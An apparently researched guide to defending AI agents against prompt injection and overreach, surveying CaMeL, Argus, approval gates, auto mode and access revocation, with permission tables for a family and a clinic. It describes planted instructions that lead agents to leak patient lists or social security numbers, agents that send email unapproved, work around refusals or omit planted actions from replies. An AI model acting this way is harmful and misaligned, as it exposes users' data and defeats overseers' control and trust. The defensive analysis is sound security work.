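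CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an interpreter runs the program, keeps labels on the data and checks security policies whenever the program calls a tool. TechSpot reports that the interpreter can block an action involving sensitive data or ask the user to confirm it.

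Suppose the practice manager writes in the staff chat, "Move Tuesday's patients and tell them." Patients can add a note when they book, so the privileged model might write a program like this simplified one:

```
for appt in list_appointments("Tuesday"):
    wish = quarantined_model("morning, afternoon or either?", appt.note)
    slot = next_free_slot(wish, after="Tuesday")
    move_appointment(appt, slot)
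    send_email(to=patient_record(appt).email,
               text=moved_notice(appt, slot))
```

The privileged model writes this without seeing any appointments. The interpreter then fetches Tuesday's list and labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it. An email address from the clinic's records and a note that a patient typed into the booking form get different labels.

One note contains a planted request to send Tuesday's list to an outside address. The quarantined model reads the note, but can return only "morning", "afternoon" or "either". At worst, the note can get that patient an afternoon appointment instead of a morning one. It can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model has already finished writing it.

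The interpreter checks that each appointment was on Tuesday's list before moving it. Before sending each email, it checks that the address came from the patient's record and that the text contains no other patient's details. The clinic would have to write these policies or adopt them from a supplier.

A fixed plan isn't enough if the program takes the address from the note, perhaps because patients sometimes write "please use my new email". An attacker could then receive a patient's notice without adding a step to the plan. The label would show that the address came from the note, so a policy could hold the email until the manager confirmed the change. This method, called information-flow control, tracks where data came from and where it may go.

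CaMeL can also fail to do what the manager wanted. A patient might write that she will be in hospital on Thursday, but the program cannot use this information and may move her appointment to Thursday. Even with no outsider involved, the privileged model can misread the request and write a plan to cancel the appointments. The interpreter would run that plan unless a policy prevented it. The policies have to include the authorisation rule to stop unrequested actions as well.

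### Security and usefulness of CaMeL

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent hands tasks to several specialists. Each agent ran CaMeL without security policies, so the test measured only the effect of fixing the plan. The table shows the percentage of 949 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
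|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. A clinic that added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would therefore make its agent somewhat less useful in order to stop attacks that already failed in this test. It might still want the protection because attackers can adapt to a model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result of zero successful attacks as general immunity.

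Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off and the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. This result probably differs from the previous test's because the type of attack was different. A fixed plan stops planted text from adding a step, but only a policy can stop it from changing the details of a step already in the plan.

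Garby and colleagues report that a newer system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without making the agent less useful. If that result holds for ordinary office work, it would remove the main objection to CaMeL. Another objection is speed, since CaMeL has to write a program where other agents only choose a tool. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

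### Enforcement in the operating system

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent. Argus, by Kashyap and colleagues, instead attaches to an existing agent on a Linux computer and checks its actions in the kernel. All the agent's file changes and network connections on that computer pass through the kernel, whichever model or tool started them.

Argus comes close to the authorisation rule. It accepts authority only from text that reached the agent through a route Argus observes, such as the user's keyboard, so web pages and emails can't grant it. A language model lists the files and internet hosts the user named and what the user wanted done with them. Ordinary code then discards any target that doesn't appear word for word in the request. If the user asks for a summary of a report, the agent may read the report but not delete it.

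Argus pauses actions that could do damage outside the task until it finds permission for them. Some necessary actions involve things the user never named, so another model judges the unclear cases. If Argus blocks an action, it ends only the process that attempted it, and the agent can try another way. By default, Argus stops the agent after ten such interventions.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with 126 attacks on agents that ran real commands. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of five runs. The paper's overall rates leave out one group of attacks for some models, so the table gives rates for all 126 attacks, recalculated from the paper's detailed results.

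| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus (%) | With Argus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.6 | 38.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 61.9 | 37.3 |

The agents' task completion rate fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. Argus was best at stopping attacks that ran unusual commands or stole credentials. It was worse at stopping attacks that read files, searched or visited websites, which legitimate tasks also do. It stopped only one of 15 attacks on GPT-5.1 in which the planted text was inside the user's own request. The authorisation rule can't stop these attacks either, because the request comes from the right person through the right channel.

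With GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 54.8% of the same attacks and completed 77.0% of tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1% and completed 98.2%. Argus and this test have the same designers, so the test may favour their approach.

Argus suits an agent that runs commands on its own computer. An agent that works through an online mail and calendar service is harder to check this way. At the kernel level, a connection that reads the calendar may look the same as one that sends the patient list, because both go to the same provider. The clinic would need a check in the mail tool, which has access to the recipient and the attachment.

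### Requests that cover almost everything

The authorisation rule requires that the request cover the action. This gives little protection if the request is "handle my inbox", which could cover replying, forwarding, deleting and paying an invoice.

Garby and colleagues found an extreme case when they ran CaMeL without policies on a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that would use whichever tool the file called for. The attacker didn't have to change the program, because it already gave control to whoever had written the file. CaMeL's designers had considered a similar case, in which a document directs a payment, to be outside what their system was meant to prevent. Four independently designed systems failed on cases like these, and Garby and colleagues see this as a limit of information-flow defences in general.

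One response is to build agents that can't accept such open-ended tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper that recommends this approach. Its designs make agents less flexible so that an attacker who plants text has less to exploit. Shi and colleagues' Progent lets the agent start with a broad task but requires approval when the agent needs another permission. They acknowledge that a vague request can still lead to a policy that allows too much.

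The clinic could define "handle my inbox" as permission to read, sort and draft. Sending to an outside address or deleting mail would need a more specific request. The practice manager would have to write more requests, but she could give standing permission for routine work, such as sending appointment confirmations to patients' recorded addresses.

### Wrong details in a permitted action

Planted text can also do harm by changing the details of an action the user wanted. In Alhindi's AgentDojo test, every attack that got past the limits used only functions the task needed. About half of these attacks sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill.

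Checking arguments prevents many of these attacks. A policy can require payments to go to an account in the clinic's records and refuse an account number taken from an email. This fails if the agent can change the records based on an email, as happened with the supplier's account, so changing a stored account needs its own valid request.

Some details must come from outside, such as the new day for a laboratory collection. A label can show that the laboratory supplied the day, but not whether the day is correct. Planted text can also influence a choice within an approved plan. If the clinic's program offered earlier appointments to urgent patients, a false note could make the quarantined model return "urgent". Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that CaMeL allows this.

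The labels can be wrong too. Peters-Gill and colleagues report Garby's finding that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes treats a value as trusted even though it depends on untrusted data. For example, a program might set a variable to "yes" or "no" depending on an email. Both words come from the trusted program, but the email determines which one the variable gets. The interpreter has to track the email's influence as well as where the words came from.

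Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to prefer the attacker's product among valid options. Kashyap and colleagues also exclude wrong content in a file the user asked the agent to edit. The rule can limit the damage in these cases, but somebody still has to check the content.

### Leaks through a group of agents

A group of agents can leak data even when each one respects its access limits. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three agents in an invented company. One searched a staff database, one sent emails, and an orchestrator took users' questions and divided the work. The database agent could read the private table, which held social security numbers, only when the person asking had permission to see it.

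The attacker had no such permission but could place text in the public table. When an authorised user asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark worked in, the database agent read the planted text and fetched everyone's social security numbers. It returned the numbers to the orchestrator with an instruction to email them to the attacker, and the orchestrator passed this on to the email agent.

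The access control worked as designed, since the user was entitled to see the numbers. But the user had asked only about Mark's department, and the system didn't check whether the request covered those numbers.

The table shows the average number of user questions it took for one attack to succeed when the attacker didn't know how the database was organised. The ranges cover three database sizes.

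| Model | Questions per successful attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. But Claude Sonnet 4 did leak data in a variant where the attack copied the numbers to the public table instead of emailing them. It also did worse as the orchestrator when GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents. The attack then succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions, because the weaker model had rephrased the planted instruction so that it no longer looked suspicious.

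Naik and colleagues point out that even one success in 500 questions could mean a leak within five days at a company of 100 people if each person asks one question a day. They recommend checking data when it enters the system, filtering messages between agents and alerting a person to suspicious activity.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL as a defense on each agent in this setup, and no attack succeeded in five trials. Five trials are too few to show much, but the design gives a better reason for confidence, because the model that plans the database search never reads the planted text.

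CaMeL can still fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues had an orchestrator send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted request to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted request, into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and planned an extra email to the outsider.

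The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two separate inputs. One is an instruction that can't contain anything from a tool, and the other holds labelled data that the receiving agent's planning model can't see. Under multi-CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models. The completion rate on the industrial maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

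The clinic would need the same separation if its shared agent could ask the practice manager's private assistant for help. The private assistant should receive a patient's email as labelled data, not as part of the shared agent's question. Multi-CaMeL works when one agent clearly gives tasks to another, but Peters-Gill and colleagues haven't yet extended it to agents that talk as equals or share a workspace, as Ash and Flux did on Discord.

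## Approval, delay, undo and stopping the agent

A permission system can automatically block an email to an unknown address. It can't determine whether the practice manager wants a particular letter to go to a particular patient, so some actions still need a person's decision. The protection this gives depends on what the person sees and how many requests they have already answered that day.

### An instruction to ask and a gate

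In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes drafting an email through Instinct, the assistant that had sent Katie Jacobs Stanton's unapproved message. Instinct sent the email while Bhatia was still working on the wording, and Bhatia then told it to always ask for permission.

Telling the agent to ask before acting probably helps, but the model can lose that instruction, as Summer Yue's agent seems to have done, or fail to follow it. An approval gate is code in the tool that sends email. It blocks each message until the tool receives approval for that exact message, even if the model never asks for it.

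When an agent asks "Shall I send this?", software may be blocking the message until the user approves it, or the agent may only have been instructed to ask. The two look the same in a chat. Whether approval is required can also depend on a setting. According to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), Claude can now send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without the user's approval if the user enables this. An owner can test for a software block by telling the agent to email the owner's own address without asking. If the message arrives, only the model's judgement prevents the agent from sending email without approval.

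Nylas, a company that connects software to mail and calendars, has a tool that sends a message only if the agent has first called a separate confirmation tool. Nylas' *Security for AI agents* presents this as protection against prompt injection. But the agent makes both calls, so a model following planted text could make both. The confirmation step protects the owner only if the software then waits for a person to approve the message.

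### What an approval request should show

Many approval requests show too little for the user to judge them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that prompts with no context leave the user "essentially guessing". Showing a technical command may not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

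In the clinic's second bad email, the agent sent a patient list to a staffing agency while looking for a doctor to cover next week. The table shows an approval request that would have given the practice manager a fair chance of stopping the email.

| Part of the request | What the practice manager sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Send one email, which the clinic can't take back |
| Recipient | The agency's full address, marked as one the clinic hasn't written to this year |
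| Content | The whole message and the attached list, opened so that she can read it |
| Source | Her own message asking for cover, and the old email that supplied the address |
| Possible answers | Approve, refuse or edit |
| If she doesn't answer | The email stays unsent |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends offering the same three answers and having the agent pause if nobody replies. It also suggests a panel showing the agent's reasons for the action. Those reasons can be useful, but they will be misleading if the agent has been misled, so the software should fill in the recipient, content and source from its own records.

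An approval request can describe an action accurately and still leave out what the user needs to know. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by learning what the agent put in the file. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed an approval request that repeats the user's original restriction word for word, then briefly states what the agent built the attachment from and where it would go.

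The user's answer to an approval request has to arrive through a channel the agent can't write to. Shane Mac's agent posted to Slack under Mac's own name, and an agent that could do the same in the approval chat could approve its own requests. ao92265's *Auto Mode*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes a setup that forwards requests to the user's phone through Telegram or Discord. The user replies yes or no with the request's number, so a "yes" meant for a calendar change can't approve a payment. The software also needs to check which account replied, and to ask again if the agent changes any detail after the approval.

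### How often people approve

The best figures on approval come from coding agents, whose users answer far more requests than a family would. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they think harder about a whole plan than about a single command.

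Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so people guarding their own mail might do better, but the lack of stakes wouldn't explain why the refusal rate fell as the session went on.

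Some users stop reading approval prompts or turn them off. In 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files, users had let the agent take every action without asking them. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. A product that stops asking after repeated approvals could therefore remove a check because the user was tired or rushed.

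### Fewer requests and better ones

Fewer approval requests do not by themselves make people better at answering them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, and another relied on a model to review them. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

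The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the unrequested actions still went ahead. The group's blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action, and 14.5 points lower than that of the automatic review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. Yan compared three complete designs, so the results don't show which feature made the difference, but they do suggest using "never" for anything the owner is sure the agent shouldn't do, such as sending patient records to a new address.

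Narrower standing approvals look more promising. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that lets the user approve future actions within set limits instead of approving everything a tool can do. Participants chose these limited approvals 3.5 times as often as they chose blanket ones in an ordinary design, and earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the agent's tool calls. The study had only 16 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. The clinic's standing permission for appointment confirmations would be such a limited approval.

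Hossain and colleagues tested whether better-designed approval requests help. They divided 80 volunteers among four designs and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Harmless requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
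| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of organising that information is less certain, because the 95% interval for this last change ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, the two fullest designs performed the same, with 7 of 30 unsafe requests approved in each.

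Better requests also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, fifty a day would take the practice manager almost half an hour. Her attention would probably fade well before the end, though twelve requests are too few to show that effect. The detailed form is therefore best kept for a few consequential actions.

### Automatic checks in place of some requests

To address approval fatigue, Anthropic offers auto mode, in which a separate model checks Claude Code's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous. A fast filter that errs towards blocking screens each action, and a slower check reviews any it flags. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026.

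The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the text that tools return, which might contain a planted request. The drawback is that the checking model can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it.

Auto mode can catch both planted requests and unrequested actions because it compares each action with what the user asked for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Auto mode blocks the cancellation because that job might belong to someone else. A similar mix-up of names sent Mac's bank report to the wrong channel.

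The table shows how often auto mode made mistakes in Anthropic's tests, which used different versions of it.

| Test | Error | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4 |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed a dangerous action | 17 |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Missed a dangerous action | 5.7 |
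| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed a dangerous action | 11 |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | Missed a dangerous action | 7 |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to an agent that takes too much initiative, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might take a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the code's history. Applying any authorisation rule involves the same difficulty of deciding whether a request covers an action.

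The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Adding their refusals to auto mode's own would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so people clicking through prompts added almost nothing. But Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes.

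Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 planted requests ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without these safeguards, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review in Codex reduced the success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, which could change that result.

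These tests all involve code, and none measures how well such a check would handle a family's messages or front door. Splitting review between software and a person may still work outside coding. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews the agent's comments to other teams himself. A clinic could similarly let software check the agent's internal drafts and calendar notes, and have a person approve messages to outsiders.

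### Two steps, a countdown or a second person

A system can hold an agent's action until somebody approves it, or it can start a countdown and let the action proceed unless somebody cancels it. The difference matters most when nobody is looking, because the action then proceeds unreviewed once the countdown ends.

| Method | If nobody responds | Suitable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step sending with one person's approval | Nothing happens | Email to a new recipient, a visitor's door code |
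| A countdown with a cancel button | The action goes ahead | Routine messages, calendar changes that are easy to reverse |
| Approval by two people | Nothing happens | Permanent deletion of records, a large payment, a new owner |

Countdowns are poorly suited to irreversible actions because the action goes ahead if nobody responds. Gmail's Undo Send gives a person up to 30 seconds to cancel a message, which helps someone who has just pressed send but does little for a practice manager who is asleep when the clinic's agent starts work at six. An agent's countdown should last long enough for a person to see the notice and run only when someone is likely to be awake.

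A second approver helps less if both people click without reading. If each refused 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were independent, two together would stop only about 25%. The second person is most useful when they know something the first doesn't. For instance, a doctor may realise that a staffing agency doesn't need patients' names. Two approvers also protect against one stolen phone, if the requests go to separate accounts. The extra delay is worthwhile only for rare actions that the clinic could never put right.

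### Planted actions that the agent doesn't mention

When a bad action gets past every check, the owner still has to find out about it. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether an agent's reply would reveal that it had carried out a planted request. The researchers gave four models 949 attack cases from the AgentDojo benchmark and used GPT-4o to judge whether the final reply mentioned the attacker's action.

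The paper compared its own attack, designed to stay hidden, with several older ones. The table shows the percentage of all 949 cases in which the agent carried out the planted request, and the percentage in which it did so without mentioning the request. No defences were in use.

| Model | Strongest older attack: carried out | Carried out and not mentioned | New attack: carried out | Carried out and not mentioned |
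|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6 | 29.7 | 55.4 | 36.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 22.0 | 11.8 | 32.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 | 9.8 | 38.5 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8 | 34.7 | 47.8 | 38.5 |

The agent's reply tends to describe what it did last. Among successful older attacks, the agent had stopped right after the planted action in 71% of those the reply revealed, while it had returned to the user's task before replying in 68% of those the reply left out. The new attack steers the agent back to that task so that the reply covers the user's request. An agent can therefore leave an action out of its reply without intending to deceive anyone.

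The models' replies often left out actions caused by the older attack too, although it wasn't designed to hide them. With three of the four models, the new attack produced more hidden actions mainly because it succeeded more often, and the share of its successes that stayed hidden was no higher than for the older attack. Defences reduced successful attacks but didn't make the remaining ones visible. When one defence checked each of Qwen3-235B's tool calls against the user's task, 11.2% of the new attacks still succeeded, and the model's replies left out nearly all of them.

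All four models are old, and newer ones follow planted requests much less often. The study also ended after one reply, so it doesn't show whether users would have noticed something later. But the weakness comes from relying on a summary, and newer models have also failed to mention obstacles in their work.

Notices about consequential actions should therefore come from the tools that carry them out. When the lock creates a code, its software should notify the parents. Nylas can notify a separate program each time an email is sent, an event is created or a contact is modified, which gives the owner a log that doesn't depend on the agent. The agent must not have permission to edit that log. A sent folder isn't a safe substitute if the agent can delete mail, because a planted request can include an instruction to delete the evidence.

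The family would soon stop reading notices if the agent sent one for every action, just as they would with approval prompts. The agent could instead notify them immediately about a new door code or a message to a stranger, and send a daily list of everything else.

### What the owner can undo

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, and should warn more strongly when recovery would be difficult. The table applies this suggestion to the two examples.

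| Action | What the owner can recover | What to arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an appointment | The old entry, though a patient may already have seen the new time | A copy of the calendar that the agent can't edit |
| Deleting mail | Messages still in the bin | No permission to empty the bin |
| Sending an email | Usually nothing, beyond asking the recipient to delete it | Approval before sending |
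| Creating a door code | Control of the lock, but not a visit that has already happened | A short period of validity |
| Paying an invoice | Sometimes the money, if the bank acts in time | A spending limit and a list of approved accounts |
| Sharing a calendar | Control of future access, but not what others have already read | No permission to change sharing |

Some irreversible actions have a reversible version that does the job almost as well. Moving mail to the bin clears an inbox as well as deleting it permanently, and an agent that drafts an email without sending it still saves the owner most of the work of writing it. An owner who gives the agent only the reversible versions has fewer actions to approve.

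### Stopping the agent from a phone

Summer Yue's messages from her phone didn't stop her agent, and refusing a permission request may not stop an agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent carried on another way. To limit this, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it can't ask the user, it ends the process.

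A working stop button sends its command to the software around the model. It should end the current run and suspend timers and scheduled jobs, or the next heartbeat could restart the agent half an hour later. If the product has no such button, the owner can cut off the tool causing the damage. A parent whose agent is deleting mail can use a phone to remove the agent's access in the mail provider's security settings. For the front door, the parent can use the lock's own app. Someone who runs the agent on a home computer also needs a way to reach that computer remotely.

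It is worth testing this before an emergency by giving the agent a long, harmless task, leaving the house and trying to stop it from a phone. The test should include an action in progress, because some services will finish a request they have already received.

Stopping the agent halfway through a task can also cause problems. If the clinic's agent has moved ten appointments but written to only four patients, the practice manager has to find the other six. The tools' logs are the best place to look, since the agent's last message may be out of date.

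### Withdrawing access and deleting copies

Stopping a run leaves the agent's access in place. To remove it, the owner should revoke the agent's tokens with each provider, such as the mail service and the lock company. Some services issue short-lived tokens that work until they expire, even after being revoked, so the owner should check the log for activity over the next few hours. The owner also has to change any password the agent had. Nylas warns that one of its API keys, which programs use to identify themselves, gives full access to every connected account. A clinic that suspects a leaked key should replace the key, because disconnecting one mailbox would leave the others exposed.

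The owner also needs to delete the agent's scheduled jobs. A job without an end date may fail while the account is disconnected, then start working again as soon as someone reconnects the account. Other things the agent set up, such as a mailbox forwarding rule, a shared calendar or a door code, can keep working without a token. They belong to the services where the agent created them and remain there until someone removes them.

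The agent's supplier may also have kept copies of the data. In August 2026 Claire Vo, who founded an AI product, disconnected Instinct from Google, and three hours later it summarised her emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) explains that Instinct had stored copies of her mail to search later. The last stored email predated the disconnection, so the case doesn't show that Instinct could still get into her Gmail account. Revoking its access had worked, but it didn't delete the stored copies.

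Another tester, Peter Yang, reported that Instinct refused to delete his Gmail records when he asked. Instinct's team later added a setting for deleting such data, according to *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software. Instinct's developer didn't answer TechCrunch's questions before the site published its article on the testers' complaints. It later said that it took such concerns seriously and had taken steps to block certain actions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026). That reply doesn't cover how long the developer keeps mail after a user disconnects.

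Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, says users can revoke access to Google by asking the agent or using the settings. Using the settings is safer because a request to the agent works only if the agent carries it out. The policy also says users can delete the data collected from Google by deleting their Instinct account. In October, Bhatia still warned that disconnecting Gmail did not delete stored emails and that users had to request deletion separately.

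Other suppliers handle copies differently, and some treat them differently depending on the connected service. According to Mistral AI's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a connector*, the company's assistant, le Chat, fetches mail and calendar entries only when needed and keeps no lasting copy of them. For services such as Google Drive, it builds a searchable index on Mistral's servers, which remains after an individual user disconnects the service.

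The clinic should find out which arrangement a supplier uses before connecting a mailbox full of patient records. After disconnecting the mailbox, the practice manager can repeat Vo's accidental test by asking the agent about an old email. A correct answer would show that a copy remains. If the agent can't answer, the supplier may still hold a copy that the agent can't search, so the clinic should also ask the supplier to confirm in writing that it has deleted any copies.

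## A worked setup for a family and a small clinic

The family and the clinic can combine these defences by deciding who may request each action the agent can take, and how. The two tables below are settings for the software that runs the agent's tools, not instructions for the model. The software refuses anything the tables don't allow.

### The family's permissions

The agent has its own account with each service. The software recognises parents and children by the permanent IDs of their chat accounts, and the agent treats text from anyone else as information rather than instructions. If the football club writes that a match has moved, the agent can only propose the change to a parent.

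| Action | Who may request it | Channel | Approval | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Parents; children for shared events and their own | Parents' chat; each child's own chat with the agent | None | Impossible once someone has read the answer |
| Add an event | Parents; children for their own activities | The same chats | None, but a parent must accept anything an outsider proposes | Delete the event |
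| Message a member | Parents and children | The same chats | None | Send a correction |
| Message an outsider | Parents | Parents' chat | A parent approves the recipient and full text | Usually impossible |
| Delete | Parents | Parents' chat | Only above five items an hour | Restore from the bin, which the agent can't empty |
| Pay | Nobody | None | The agent has no payment tool | Nothing to undo |
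| Unlock the door | Parents; a child's request goes to the parents | Parents' chat | A parent confirms each timed code | Cancel the code in the lock's app |
| Create a scheduled job | Parents | Parents' chat | A parent confirms the stored record and its end date | Delete the job from the scheduler's list |

The agent can create a door code for set hours but can't open the lock directly. It never invites guests from outside the family to the events it adds, because an attacker could otherwise read stolen details in an event's description, as happened with Gemini.

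### The clinic's permissions

| Action | Who may request it | Channel | Approval | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Staff, for entries their own accounts can open | Staff chat; a private chat for patient details | None | Impossible once someone has read the answer |
| Add an event | Staff; patients and laboratories for their own bookings | Staff chat; booking form; authenticated mail from the laboratory | None within these limits | Restore from a copy the agent can't edit |
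| Message a member | Staff | Staff chat | None, but no patient details in group channels | Send a correction |
| Message an outsider | Staff | Staff chat | The practice manager or a deputy, except for appointment confirmations to recorded addresses | Usually impossible |
| Delete | Practice manager | Staff chat | Every time, and never for patient records | Restore from the bin |
| Pay | Practice manager | Staff chat | The manager and a doctor, in the bank's own app | Sometimes possible through the bank |
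| Unlock the door | Nobody | None | The agent has no access to a lock | Nothing to undo |
| Create a scheduled job | Practice manager or deputy | Staff chat | Every time, for 90 days at most | Delete the job and anything it set up |

The limit on reading the calendar addresses the mistake of letting a calendar bot read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) uses this mistake as an example. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote that guidance with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

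The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and patient mail is sensitive. A clinic following this advice strictly would let the agent handle the staff rota, room bookings and deliveries, but keep it out of patient mail. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access in stages, so the table is best read as the most the agent should ever be able to do. The clinic could start with the rota and decide about patient mail after some months of checking the logs.

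### An invitation with a planted request

A stranger sends the family an invitation whose description contains an instruction for the agent to create a door code. The calendar hides the invitation because the sender is unknown. If the invitation comes from the football club's hijacked account instead, it gets through, and the model may follow the planted text. The lock software then rejects the command because there is no confirmed request from the parents' chat. The agent can still write freely to family members, so the planted text could put a false event or a dangerous link in the morning summary.

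At the clinic, the planted text is a request for the patient list, and the mail tool holds the agent's email until the practice manager approves it. Suppose the model follows one planted request in 200 and the manager approves a quarter of the bad emails she sees. If the two are independent, about one attempt in 800 succeeds. She will probably notice repeated attempts before one succeeds, because she refuses three out of four bad emails and can then block the sender, but a single success would give the attacker the list.

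### A copied display name

If someone opens a chat account under the mother's name and asks for a door code, the software ignores the message because the account ID doesn't match hers. If the chat service doesn't supply a reliable ID, the request still needs confirmation in the parents' chat, which the impostor can't enter.

A teenager holding the mother's unlocked phone can both request a door code and confirm it. The only remaining safeguard is the notice the lock sends to the father, and a friend may be inside before he reads it. The parents could require a fingerprint or PIN to confirm door codes.

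The clinic has the same protection in its chat system. An email signed by the practice manager has no authority because email isn't an agreed channel for staff requests. A thief who takes over her real account could approve messages to outsiders, but couldn't make a payment without the doctor's approval in the bank's app.

### A result sent to the wrong channel

Suppose a parent asks for the family's holiday dates. The software sends each answer back to the chat where the request came from, using the chat's permanent ID, so the agent can't pick the neighbours' group by mistake. If a parent entered the wrong ID during setup, the error will repeat until someone notices, and by then the neighbours will have read the dates. Sending a harmless test message to every stored destination would reveal the wrong ID.

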